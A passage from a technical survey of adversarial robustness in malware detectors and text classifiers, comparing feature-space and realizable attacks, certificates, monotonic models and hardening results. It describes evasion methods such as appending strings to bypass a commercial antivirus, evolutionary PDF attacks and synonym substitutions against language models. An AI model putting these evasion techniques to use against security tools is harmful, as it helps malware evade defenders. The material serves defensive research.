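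Supporters of these tests would naturally reply by shrinking the perturbation set. With x1 fixed and x2 free to increase, the toy test ranks the two detectors correctly. Tong and colleagues did this for PDF malware by identifying the features the malware needs and holding them fixed during hardening. But a large ball was attractive partly because the defender didn't need to know which features those were. Shrinking the set requires identifying them, and a mistake can remove real attacks from the test.

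### Forced errors

The square of radius 2 around (3, 0) includes the point (1, 2). Suppose a harmless program has that vector because it makes one suspicious call for a legitimate reason and contains two of the harmless strings. A detector that is robust on the whole square must flag this program. The original toy detector flags it. The calls-only detector correctly lets it through, so it fails the test at radius 2.

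More data or a better algorithm can't remove this conflict. If the developer also wants robustness in a square of the same size around every harmless file, the conflict begins at twice the distance, where the two squares touch.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied the same problem in images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true class doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class changes. Training a model to ignore every change within a norm ball makes it less sensitive, but may make it too invariant. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly invariant models still classify it as a 3.

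The trade-off appears whenever distance is a poor guide to the true class. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input of another class, and suppose that some input of the same class as x lies farther away. A ball around x with a radius smaller than ε* leaves out the faraway input, so a robust model may still misclassify it. A ball that reaches ε* includes the input of the other class, so a robust model must misclassify that input. In the toy malware example, the harmless program is at distance 2 and the malware with twelve added strings is at distance 12, so any square that covers the real attack also covers the harmless program.

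Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as classifying every input correctly, because with such a distance one could give each input the label of its nearest labeled neighbor.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier that had a robustness certificate. For 87% of the test images, the certificate guaranteed that the classifier's correct answer would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered images so that people would read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed the original answer even when the right answer had changed.

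Forced errors can make a system less secure as well as less accurate. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified examples until the model gets one wrong. A defense that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier. In malware detection, a forced error like the one at (1, 2) instead blocks a harmless program.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's coauthors, disagreed with part of this argument. He held that a model's security depends less on how many errors it makes than on how easily attackers can find and repeat them, and that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness for the conditions they expect in deployment. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one hardened image model is better than an undefended one only if attackers using a specified method are present at least 7.1% of the time. Such a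 calculation can justify some forced errors. But if no attacker can reach the points that force them, the errors do not improve security, and the defender would do better to remove those points from the set.

### Weak features and weak learning

Shrinking the set doesn't help when a real edit gives malware the same feature vector as a harmless file. Suppose a harmless program has the vector (3, 4), and the attacker can add strings without side effects. Adding four strings to the malware gives it the same vector, so no detector that uses only these two features can classify both files correctly.

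Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, call this a feature vulnerability. They contrast it with a learning vulnerability, where the attack reaches a region that has little or no training data and that the model happens to classify as harmless. Retraining on attacked examples can fix a learning vulnerability but not a feature vulnerability.

They express the difference as a sum. Let f be the best possible classifier for ordinary files and f′ the best possible one for attacked files, and write E for the error rate on ordinary files and E_a for the error rate under attack. Then:

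E_a(f) − E(f) = [E_a(f′) − E(f)] + [E_a(f) − E_a(f′)]

The first bracket is the feature vulnerability, the extra error that remains after ideal retraining. The second is the learning vulnerability, the extra error that retraining can remove. If an attack raises the error rate from 2% to 40%, and the best retrained classifier would bring it down to 30%, the feature vulnerability is 28 percentage points and the learning vulnerability is 10.

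Maiorca and colleagues built a detector for Flash files, a format then common for web animations and video, and tested it with a simulated attack that could only add content. After 100 changes, the detectors based on support vector machines (a standard classifier) missed every attacked file. Adding 3,000 attacked examples to the training data helped only a little. After this retraining, the attack also made the malware look more like harmless files, and a measure of how much it increases the overlap between the two groups rose from 0.076 to 0.131. The measure assumes that both groups follow bell curves of the same shape, so it shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

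Critics conclude that hardening often targets the wrong part of the system. Gimenez and colleagues note that an attacker can change almost any of a program's static features, which a detector reads without running the program, just by padding the file. They argue that the solution should begin with the feature map.

The Flash study also suggests that feature-space attacks can help defenders. Maiorca and colleagues used one to find the weak features and built only a few working files by hand to show that the edits were possible. Retraining on the simulated attacks improved detection of new malware. One support vector machine trained on malware from before 2016 caught 85.1% of malware from 2016 when its training data included the attacked examples, and 69.5% when it didn't. But the test contained only malware, so a detector that had simply become more likely to flag any file would also have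 scored higher.

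## Whether the perturbation set contains the real attacks

The case for using unrealizable attacks as worst-case tests depends on the perturbation set containing every real attack. A set can include vast numbers of impossible vectors, which is what critics mostly complain about, and still miss the real attacks that matter, so a model may pass the test and remain easy to evade.

### Unrealizable does not mean stronger

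The toy detector scores a file as 2·x1 − 0.5·x2. It passes the test, and has a certificate, on the square of radius 1 around the malware at (3, 0), where the lowest score is 3.5. But an attacker who adds 20 harmless strings produces a file at (3, 20), which scores −4 and gets past the detector.

The simulated attacker could remove a system call that the malware needs, which a real attacker can't do without breaking the malware. But the detector's weakness was in the strings, and the simulated attacker could add only one string, while a real attacker can add as many as they like.

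Something very similar happened to Cylance's antivirus, a commercial product that used a neural network. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber got known malware past it by appending a particular set of strings to each file. They reported success with about 85% of the malicious files they tried, while Cylance found 50% in its own tests. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The center expected that attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features.

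Software is vulnerable to this kind of attack because an edit can change many features without changing what the program does. Chen and colleagues describe PDFs using 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the document's object tree. Editing the metadata branch changes at most 4 features, while editing the pages branch can change 1,195. An L1 ball of radius 4 excludes most page insertions. A ball of radius 1,195 includes them all, but it also lets the simulated attacker change any set of up to 1,195 features, including those that belong to the exploit. Enlarging the ball to contain the real attacks therefore reintroduces the false alarms and forced errors that critics object to.

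Herzog and colleagues tested how well defenses against norm-bounded attacks work when attackers aren't limited by the norm. They compared Android malware detectors, including LSE-Forest, a tree-based model built to resist norm-bounded attacks. Their strongest attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. All the malware that LSE-Forest had caught before the attack evaded it afterward, and the same was true of an ordinary random forest. Before the attack, LSE-Forest had an F1 score of 24.2 and the random forest 38.3. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malicious.) Herzog and colleagues used stored records of how each piece of code changes the features, so they did not rebuild and run every app.

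### What a failed search leaves open

Suppose that containment does hold. The tester still has to find the worst point in the set, or prove a limit on how bad it can be. Four quantities matter here:

- a is the highest loss that a search finds in S(x).
- s is the true maximum loss over S(x).
- c is the upper bound on that loss that a certificate provides.
- r is the true maximum loss over R(z), the vectors a real attacker can reach.

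| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| a ≤ s | Proved, because every point the search reports lies in S(x) |
| s ≤ c | Proved by the certificate |
| r ≤ s | Assumed, unless someone can show containment |

The last two links give r ≤ s ≤ c, so a low c limits what any real attacker can do. Both r and a are at most s, but either may be the larger, so a failed search does not rule out successful real attacks, even when the set contains them all.

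A small change to the toy detector shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the first two harmless strings adds 2 points to the score, perhaps because padding looks suspicious, and each further string subtracts 1. Fix x1 at 3 and let x2 range from 0 to 20, so the set contains everything the attacker can do. Starting at x2 = 0, gradient descent moves toward fewer strings, the projection returns x2 to 0, and the search reports a lowest score of 6. An attacker who adds 13 strings gets a score of −1. Random starting points would soon find these lower scores here, but with thousands of features there are far too many regions to try.

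An interval bound, which takes the worst value of each part of the score separately, would not have missed it. The first two strings add at least 0 points and the other 18 subtract at most 18, so the score is at least 6 + 0 − 18 = −12. This bound is loose, since the true minimum is −8, but it correctly does not certify the detector. If the attacker could add only five strings, the same calculation would give a bound of 3 and prove the detector safe.

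Chen and colleagues measured this gap on a PDF malware detector, a neural network they had hardened against edits to the files. When a gradient attack could insert anything under one branch of the document, the network still caught 84.6% of the malware. The verified detection rate against the same insertions was 0%, so the true rate lies somewhere between 0% and 84.6%. When the attack could insert content under all 42 branches, the network caught 94.7%. True robustness can't be higher on the larger set, so the attack must have searched it less well.

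A better search for attacks narrows the gap. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) pairs an Android malware detector with a second model that flags inputs unlike the training data, so an attacker has to get past both. If the detector is smooth enough, the combined search problem can have a single peak, which gradient methods can approach reliably. On one dataset, the hardened detector kept at least 83.45% accuracy under 27 attacks, and its accuracy without attacks fell by less than 2.16%. One exception was an attack that imitated 10 different harmless apps and kept whichever version got through. The paper's guarantee concerns how well training converges, which is weaker than a certificate for each file.

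A certificate settles the link between s and c, but it doesn't make containment any less uncertain. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, use randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. They divide the 2,381 features of a Windows file into groups of about 50. For each copy, they set a random fifth of the groups to zero and add noise to some of the remaining features. They use the winning class's share of the 50 votes to derive a radius in feature space within which the verdict should hold. That share is only an estimate, so even if all 50 copies agree, a 95% confidence interval of the kind they use puts the true share above about 93%.

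Giri and colleagues' defense targets metamorphic engines, which rewrite a program's code without changing what it does. The certificate covers a rewritten program only if its feature vector stays within the radius, and nothing requires a metamorphic engine to keep it there. Other smoothing methods certify edits to a file's raw bytes, but Herzog and colleagues note that these guarantees also cover only edits of bounded size.

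### Monotonic classifiers

Some researchers start from the edits that attackers can make and design the features, the perturbation set and the model around them, so that they can argue for containment instead of assuming it. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) does this with a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when a feature value rises, so edits that only raise feature values can't get detected malware past it. The perturbation set contains every vector that is at least as large as x in each coordinate. It has no radius, so the guarantee holds for any number of such edits, and it holds even if the attacker knows the whole model.

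Most of the work is in choosing features for which the premise is true. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features from an earlier detector to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They kept features that are hard to change, or easy to change in only one direction, and dropped those that attackers can set as they like. This ruled out network addresses, which attackers can change by moving to another server, and most of the information in a file's header. Eight categories remained, with about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

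Some of the remaining features needed redesigning:

- **Signatures.** Removing a digital signature is easy, but getting one from a trusted company is hard. The new feature is 1 when the signature is missing, so removing a signature can only raise the score.
- **Packers.** Malware authors often use packers, tools that hide a program's contents. Switching packers would turn one feature off and another on, so a single feature records whether the file uses any packer at all.
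- **Libraries.** A program can list a library in advance or load it while running. Attackers can easily swap one method for the other, so one feature covers both.

Incer and colleagues trained and tested their monotonic classifier on 1.1 million programs. It caught an average of 61.9% of malware over five training dates, at a false positive rate of 1%. An ordinary classifier that used all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call the gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The two classifiers also use different features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the monotonic constraint itself.

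A defender can recover most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one does. One such combination caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier caught 56% of the malware, and the guarantee covers only those detections. An attacker might still get the other 17% past the ordinary classifier.

Microsoft uses a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus, where it added monotonic models alongside ordinary ones in late 2018. It reports that the monotonic models catch less malware overall, but that each month one of them blocks malware its other models would have missed on about 200,000 devices.

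The guarantee depends on judgments about what attackers can easily do. Incer and colleagues treat imported functions as hard to remove, but acknowledge that a malware author could probably get the same functionality another way. They also assume that attackers can't obtain a trusted signature. Microsoft reports that attackers do get trusted certificates, often by impersonating legitimate businesses, and its monotonic models ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues trust only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. This rule would exclude a newly invented company, but it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a listed company's signing key.

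### The cost of ignoring harmless evidence

A monotonic detector can't treat any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of some malware, the detector must score the app at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues report that this happens for 32% of the malware in their Android data when detectors read only a fixed list of 10,000 strings. The figure falls to 3% when detectors read every string, because most malware then has some feature that distinguishes it from harmless apps.

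Their detector, MalSets, therefore uses a general text encoder to turn every string in an app into a vector, including strings that never appeared in training. A small network computes 200 values from each vector. For each of the 200, MalSets keeps only the largest value across the app's strings. Adding strings can raise these maxima but never lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of them with no negative weights, so adding strings can't lower the score either.

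Herzog and colleagues tried five attacks on MalSets, all of which add code from harmless apps, and none evaded it. Constraining only part of a model doesn't work. When they required non-negative weights in just the last layer of an older neural network, their strongest attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer. The constraint also cut the network's F1 score from 37.5 to 17.5.

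MalSets has an F1 score of 38.4, about 20% lower than the 48.1 for the same design without the monotonic constraint. Three other monotonic detectors lose between 23% and 65% relative to their unconstrained versions. MalSets still narrowly beats ten of the twelve other detectors in the comparison when nobody is attacking. The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features. Herzog and colleagues consider removing such features from an app without breaking the malware an open problem. They also exclude poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

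### Monotonic detectors on latent features

Gimenez and colleagues prove that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic detector on some latent features, meaning new features computed from the original ones. The proof ranks all feature vectors by the score that the detector gives them and uses the position in this ranking as the new feature. The score rises with this feature by definition. Because the detector is robust, the attacker's edits can't lower the feature. (Strictly, the proof needs the score never to fall, while the paper's definition of robustness only requires that a "malicious" verdict never change. Using the verdict itself as the score, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, removes the difference.)

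The theorem doesn't show how to find a robust detector, since the latent feature may just be the score of a detector that is already robust. But it suggests looking for combinations of features that attackers can't lower. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to the equivalent CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the first count by 1 and raises the second by 1. A monotonic detector that uses the first count is vulnerable, but the sum of the two counts doesn't change.

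Gimenez and colleagues' system, ERDALT, learns such sums from examples of attacks. Let δ be the change that one edit makes to the feature vector. Training pushes a linear map L toward values where L(δ) has no negative entries for any known δ, and a monotonic network then classifies L(x). After n edits:

L(x + δ1 + … + δn) = L(x) + L(δ1) + … + L(δn) ≥ L(x)

The inequality holds in every coordinate, so the score can't fall. This argument requires the training data to include every possible δ. It also assumes that an edit changes the features by the same amount in every program, but Pierazzi and colleagues found that the same inserted code can have different side effects in different programs. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust and do not claim a certificate for it.

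The ERDALT evaluation ran eight automated attacks on Windows malware detectors, each limited to a minute per file, using 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. With the standard EMBER features, every attack failed on 82% of the files against an ordinary neural network and on 96% against ERDALT. A monotonic network without ERDALT's learned sums did worse than the ordinary one, at 71.5%. A monotonic classifier is safe only if an attacker's changes don't lower its features, and many EMBER features can fall when an attacker adds content. For example, adding text to a file lowers the share of every byte value that the text doesn't contain.

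Gimenez and colleagues also hand-picked 40 features, such as the number of sections in the file, that an attacker without the malware's source code should find hard to lower. A monotonic network on these features has a real guarantee against that attacker, and none of the attacks evaded it. But it scored a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one only 69.0% of the time, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network on the same features and 50% for guessing. The guarantee also doesn't cover malware authors who have their own source code and can remove an import before compiling the program.

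### Verified training on the structure of a PDF

Chen and colleagues limit where in a PDF the attacker may edit, but not how much. Their perturbation sets cover arbitrary insertions or deletions within a chosen number of the 42 branches directly below the document's root. The sets contain every real attack that stays within these limits because, as the features are defined, an insertion under one branch can only switch that branch's path features from 0 to 1, and a deletion can only switch them from 1 to 0. The sets also include broken files, such as a PDF with only some of the objects that its malicious script needs.

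During training, Chen and colleagues minimize the ordinary loss plus a verified upper bound on the loss over the perturbation set. They add this bound only for malicious files. The table gives the false positive rate and the percentage of malicious test files for which they proved that no allowed edit changes the verdict.

| Detector | False positives | Deletion in one branch | Insertion in one branch | Deletion in two branches | Insertion in all branches |
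|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 |
| Hardened with simulated edits | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78 | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 |
| Verified training, one-branch edits | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 |
| Verified training, one-branch edits and insertion in all branches | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.99 |

Verified training against one-branch edits lowers accuracy only from 99.95% to 99.74%, but the detector would flag about 560 of every 100,000 harmless PDFs instead of 70. Training against insertions in every branch raises this to about 1,890. The monotonic detector has a similar false positive rate and gives strong guarantees against insertions, but hardly any against deletions.

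Real attackers don't have to stay within one branch. Chen and colleagues ran an evolutionary attack, which repeatedly makes random changes to real PDFs and builds on the most successful versions. Given enough time, it got all the malware it started from past the detector trained on one-branch edits, though it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. So the training made attacks outside the set harder but didn't prevent them. Another attack inserts the malicious code into a harmless PDF instead of editing a malicious one. The same detector caught none of these files, and the version whose training also covered insertions everywhere caught 50.8%.

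An unrealizable attack can point to a real weakness, as one did with the monotonic detector. This feature-space attack defeated the detector on every malicious test file by changing at most 15 features. When Chen and colleagues turned the resulting vectors into PDFs, none of the files was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the exploit. They then wrote an attack that combines deletions with moving the exploit to another place in the document where it can still run. The new attack produced working malware and defeated the detector on every file they tried, changing at most ten features.

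### Certified word substitutions

With text, a tester can list the allowed edits and build a set certain to contain them. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word in a text with one of up to eight similar words. They choose these words using word vectors designed to keep opposites far apart, and use a language model to filter out substitutions that would make the text implausible. A typical movie review in their data has about 10^31 allowed versions, too many to check one by one.

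Jia and colleagues draw a box around the vectors of each word and its substitutes. Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the vectors (1, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 1). The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second. It includes points such as (1, 0), which belong to no word, but it also contains every allowed word, so the link r ≤ s is proved for every attacker who sticks to the listed substitutions. They then pass the box through the network, computing the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, until they have a bound on the loss.

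The impossible points make the bound looser. If a model scores a word by adding its two coordinates, the lowest score for a real word in this example is 2, but the lowest score in the box is 1. If the score must be above 1.5, the model is safe against every real word but can't be certified. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network on the bound. They also add a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that a box fits each group of substitutes more closely.

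*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a simplex, which in this example is the triangle with the three words at its corners. The sum of the coordinates is lowest at a corner, so the triangle gives the exact answer of 2. The paper applies this method to character and word substitutions.

On movie reviews with adversarially chosen word substitutions, Jia and colleagues' certified training achieved 75% accuracy, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on extra examples with substituted words. The simplex paper reports that its verified models had ordinary accuracy comparable to that of other models. Some later methods lose more ordinary accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that a rival certified method, SAFER, gained some robustness but reduced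 ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%.

In the same paper, interval bounds were unusable for BERT, a much deeper language model, because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of movie reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

These certificates cover only the listed substitutions. Jia and colleagues cite work in which attackers fooled language models by adding distracting sentences, paraphrasing the text or introducing typos. A model certified on all 10^31 versions of a review may still fail if someone adds a sentence to the review.

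## Whether hardening against unrealizable attacks stops real ones

Few defenders can prove that the region they harden against contains every real attack, and hardening gives no guarantee about points its search never visited. A model that learns to resist feature vectors no real input could produce may still resist real attacks if both exploit the same weaknesses. Researchers test this by hardening one copy of a classifier on a feature-space attack and another on a realizable attack, then running realizable attacks against both. In some experiments the feature-space copy withstands every attack, while in others it does no better than an unhardened classifier.

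### Four PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues ran the comparison on four detectors of malicious PDFs. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, examine a document's structure. SL2013 has 6,087 yes-or-no features for paths in the object tree, like those Chen and colleagues used. Hidost merges paths with similar meanings, which leaves 961 features. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which examines content and metadata through 135 features, such as the file size and how often certain keywords appear. One version keeps these as real numbers, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

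The realizable attack, EvadeML, is an evolutionary attack on actual PDFs, like the one in Chen and colleagues' tests. It makes 48 variants of a malicious file by randomly inserting, deleting and swapping objects, taking new material from harmless PDFs. Each variant runs in a sandbox, an isolated system, to check whether it still behaves maliciously, and the detector scores it. The attack builds on the best variants for up to 20 generations. EvadeML needs the detector's scores but doesn't need to know how the detector works.

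The feature-space attack looks for the vector x that minimizes

f(x) + λ·‖x − x_M‖²

where x_M is the malware's original vector and f(x) is the detector's score. There is no ball with a hard edge here. The attacker pays a rising price for distance, and a smaller λ makes distance cheaper. The search picks a feature at random, sets it to the best value, and carries on until no single change helps. It then repeats the process from other random starting points.

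The hardening loop is the same for both attacks. Each round adds the attack's vectors to the training data with the label "malicious" and retrains the detector, until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds has passed. EvadeML is slow, so Tong and colleagues ran it on only 40 malicious files per round. For the final test, they ran it again on 100 other malicious files. The table gives the percentage of these files for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector.

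| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space hardening | Feature-space hardening, conserved features fixed | Hardening on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2 | 100 | not defined | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Ordinary feature-space hardening blocked EvadeML completely on the real-valued PDFRate, but 38% of the test malware still got past SL2013 and 30% got past Hidost. The detectors in the last column had an advantage because they were trained on the same attack used to test them.

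The exception is the version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features, which resisted EvadeML without any hardening. It uses the same 135 features as the version that EvadeML defeated 98 times out of 100. Reducing those features to yes-or-no values worked slightly better than ten rounds of retraining on the attack.

### Conserved features

The fourth column of the table is for a feature-space attack that can't change conserved features, which are those an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. Tong and colleagues found these features automatically. They deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in the sandbox. If the malicious behavior disappeared, they tried replacing the object with one from a harmless file. If that also broke the malware, they counted the corresponding feature as conserved for that PDF.

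A feature may be essential in one file and dispensable in another, so the researchers dropped any feature that was dispensable at least three times as often as it was essential. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features. One conserved feature is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the document.

Statistics alone would not have found this list. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to pick the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved. Many features that distinguish malware reflect its writers' habits, such as leaving the author field blank, and an attacker can easily change them. Expert judgment was unreliable too. An expert would probably choose only the features that involve JavaScript. Holding only those fixed gave 100% robustness on SL2013 but 53% on Hidost, which is worse than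 holding none fixed.

Fixing features can help, even though a model that is robust on a large perturbation set is also robust on any smaller set inside it, because hardening uses only the points that the search finds. On the toy detector with λ = 0.005, the search removes all three suspicious calls and adds 50 harmless strings, ending at (0, 50). Plenty of harmless files also have no suspicious calls and many harmless strings, so the detector must either get the example wrong or start flagging those files. With the calls fixed, the search ends at (3, 50), which a real attacker can reach and a detector can learn to flag with far fewer errors. Something similar probably happened with the PDF detectors.

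Hardening detectors with impossible feature-space examples makes them worse at classifying ordinary files at strict thresholds. Averaged over all thresholds, the hardened detectors still do well, ranking a random malicious file above a random harmless one about 99% of the time. But Hidost caught considerably less malware when its false positive rate had to stay below 1%, and so did the real-valued PDFRate below about 1.5%. Low false positive rates matter in practice because a mail filter that sees a million harmless PDFs would raise 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 1%. Retraining on EvadeML caused almost no loss in this range, and fixing the conserved features recovered much of the loss from feature-space hardening.

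### Attacks that neither detector had seen

A defender rarely knows which attack is coming, so Tong and colleagues also tested the detectors on several attacks not used in hardening. One of them, MalGAN, trains a neural network to add features to malware until the detector classifies it as benign. In most cases, detectors hardened on EvadeML caught 0% of this modified malware, while those hardened in feature space with conserved features fixed caught 100% in every case.

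This reverses the ranking in the table, but the MalGAN test is favorable to feature-space hardening because MalGAN edits feature vectors directly, much like the attack the winning detectors had trained on. EvadeML makes a limited number of edits to real documents and may never have produced vectors like MalGAN's. Tong and colleagues never turned MalGAN's output into PDFs, but treated it as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker could do by adding the matching objects.

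Hardening in feature space also worked better than hardening on EvadeML against the attacks that did use real files. Mimicry+ makes malware resemble the harmless PDFs that the detector scores as most benign. It got most files past the real-valued PDFRate hardened on EvadeML, but the version hardened in feature space resisted it. Another attack rewrote tags such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal code, which PDFRate's feature extractor could not read. A detector that used only the conserved features then caught nothing, and the real-valued PDFRate hardened on EvadeML caught 30%. The versions hardened in feature space caught 98% to 100%, so they must have learned to use other evidence as well.

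Reverse mimicry, which inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF, was harder to stop. It defeated most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML, and some of its files also got past the structural detectors with conserved features fixed. The script can sit at a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record, and retraining can't fix this weakness in their features.

### Text, botnets and Windows malware

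*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) made the same kind of comparison in three other fields.

For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms, turning a "poorly executed comedy" into a "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes single characters and might change "poorly" to "pKorly". For botnets, the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes related traffic features together so that, for example, packet counts stay consistent with byte counts. The unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent, which ignores such rules. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits program files and checks in a sandbox that they still work, and the unrealistic attack was again projected gradient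 descent.

The table gives the percentage of realistically attacked examples that each model classified correctly.

| Task and realistic attack | No hardening | Hardening on unrealistic examples | Hardening on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
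| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Hardening with unrealistic examples fully protected botnet detectors against real attacks, partly protected text models, and gave malware detectors almost no protection. Adding more of these examples made no difference. Text models hardened with four times as many typos were still less robust than those hardened with synonyms, and increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no effect.

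The text models were also tested against PWWS, another synonym attack. This comparison is fairer because none of the models had trained on PWWS. Training on typos gave between a third and just over half of the improvement that training on TextFooler examples gave, compared with an eighth to a third when the test attack was TextFooler.

Realistic examples take longer to make than unrealistic ones. TextFooler took 0.7 seconds per example and DeepWordBug 0.15. On the same traffic, FENCE took 0.95 seconds and projected gradient descent 0.12. The gap was much larger for malware, where AIMED took 45.3 seconds and projected gradient descent 0.002. Making 1,500 training examples with AIMED takes about 19 hours, which is practical. But one machine would need about 29 years to attack every file in a dataset of 20 million, the scale at which Doan and colleagues worked.

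Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a genetic search in feature space that obeys known rules about Windows files. It took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED. After hardening with MoEvA2, detection was 75.75%, slightly lower than with no hardening.

To explain the different outcomes, they compared the direction and distance that the two kinds of attack move an example. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In the toy example, adding strings moves the malware in the direction (0, 1) and the search of the small square moves it in the direction (−1, 1), so the similarity is 0.71. Their other measure, aggressiveness, is the distance an attack moves an example divided by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants to imitate.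 An attack with an aggressiveness of 1 moves malware as far as the nearest correctly classified harmless file, though not necessarily toward it.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
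| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

### What the three cases tested

The botnet experiment comes close to a direct test of the containment argument. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave FENCE and projected gradient descent the same budget, an L2 distance of 12, so every vector FENCE could produce lay inside the ball that projected gradient descent searched. Both attacks also relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Hardening on the impossible traffic from projected gradient descent protected against FENCE, and it reduced accuracy on unmodified traffic less than hardening on FENCE did. However, the experiment did not test attacks that changed the traffic by an L2 distance of more than 12.

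The botnet results for Rbot and Virut are weaker than they appear. Without hardening, the Rbot detector ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic only 63.5% of the time and the Virut detector 80%, where guessing would give 50%. As in the Flash study, the robustness test contained no harmless examples, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. The Neris result is more convincing because its detector ranked traffic correctly about 97% of the time both before and after hardening.

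In the malware experiment, containment failed badly. On average, the real attack, AIMED, moved a file 42 times as far as the nearest harmless one, and the simulated attack, projected gradient descent, moved it a fiftieth of that distance. (A few extreme files may dominate AIMED's average.) Because the simulated attacker was so much weaker than the real one, the failure is little evidence about sets that are too large.

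A second handicap was that the malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on a neural network trained on the same data. Vectors that fool the network may not fool the forest, and training the forest on those that don't does little to harden it. The surrogate network can't be the whole explanation, though, because MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients and still didn't help. Feature-space hardening can help with Windows malware, as it did for Doan and colleagues' detectors against real modified files.

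Both attacks in the text experiment are realizable, at least where nobody corrects the spelling first, since anyone can type "pKorly" and submit it. Dyrmishi and colleagues call DeepWordBug unrealistic because its edits are conspicuous, and a spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. The experiment shows that training on DeepWordBug's typos gives only limited protection against TextFooler's synonyms.

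### Android detectors and a newer test on Windows

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) applied the PDF study's retraining loop and feature-space search to Android malware. They tested DREBIN, MaMaDroid, and a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. MaMaDroid's features are the probabilities that code in one part of an app calls code in another.

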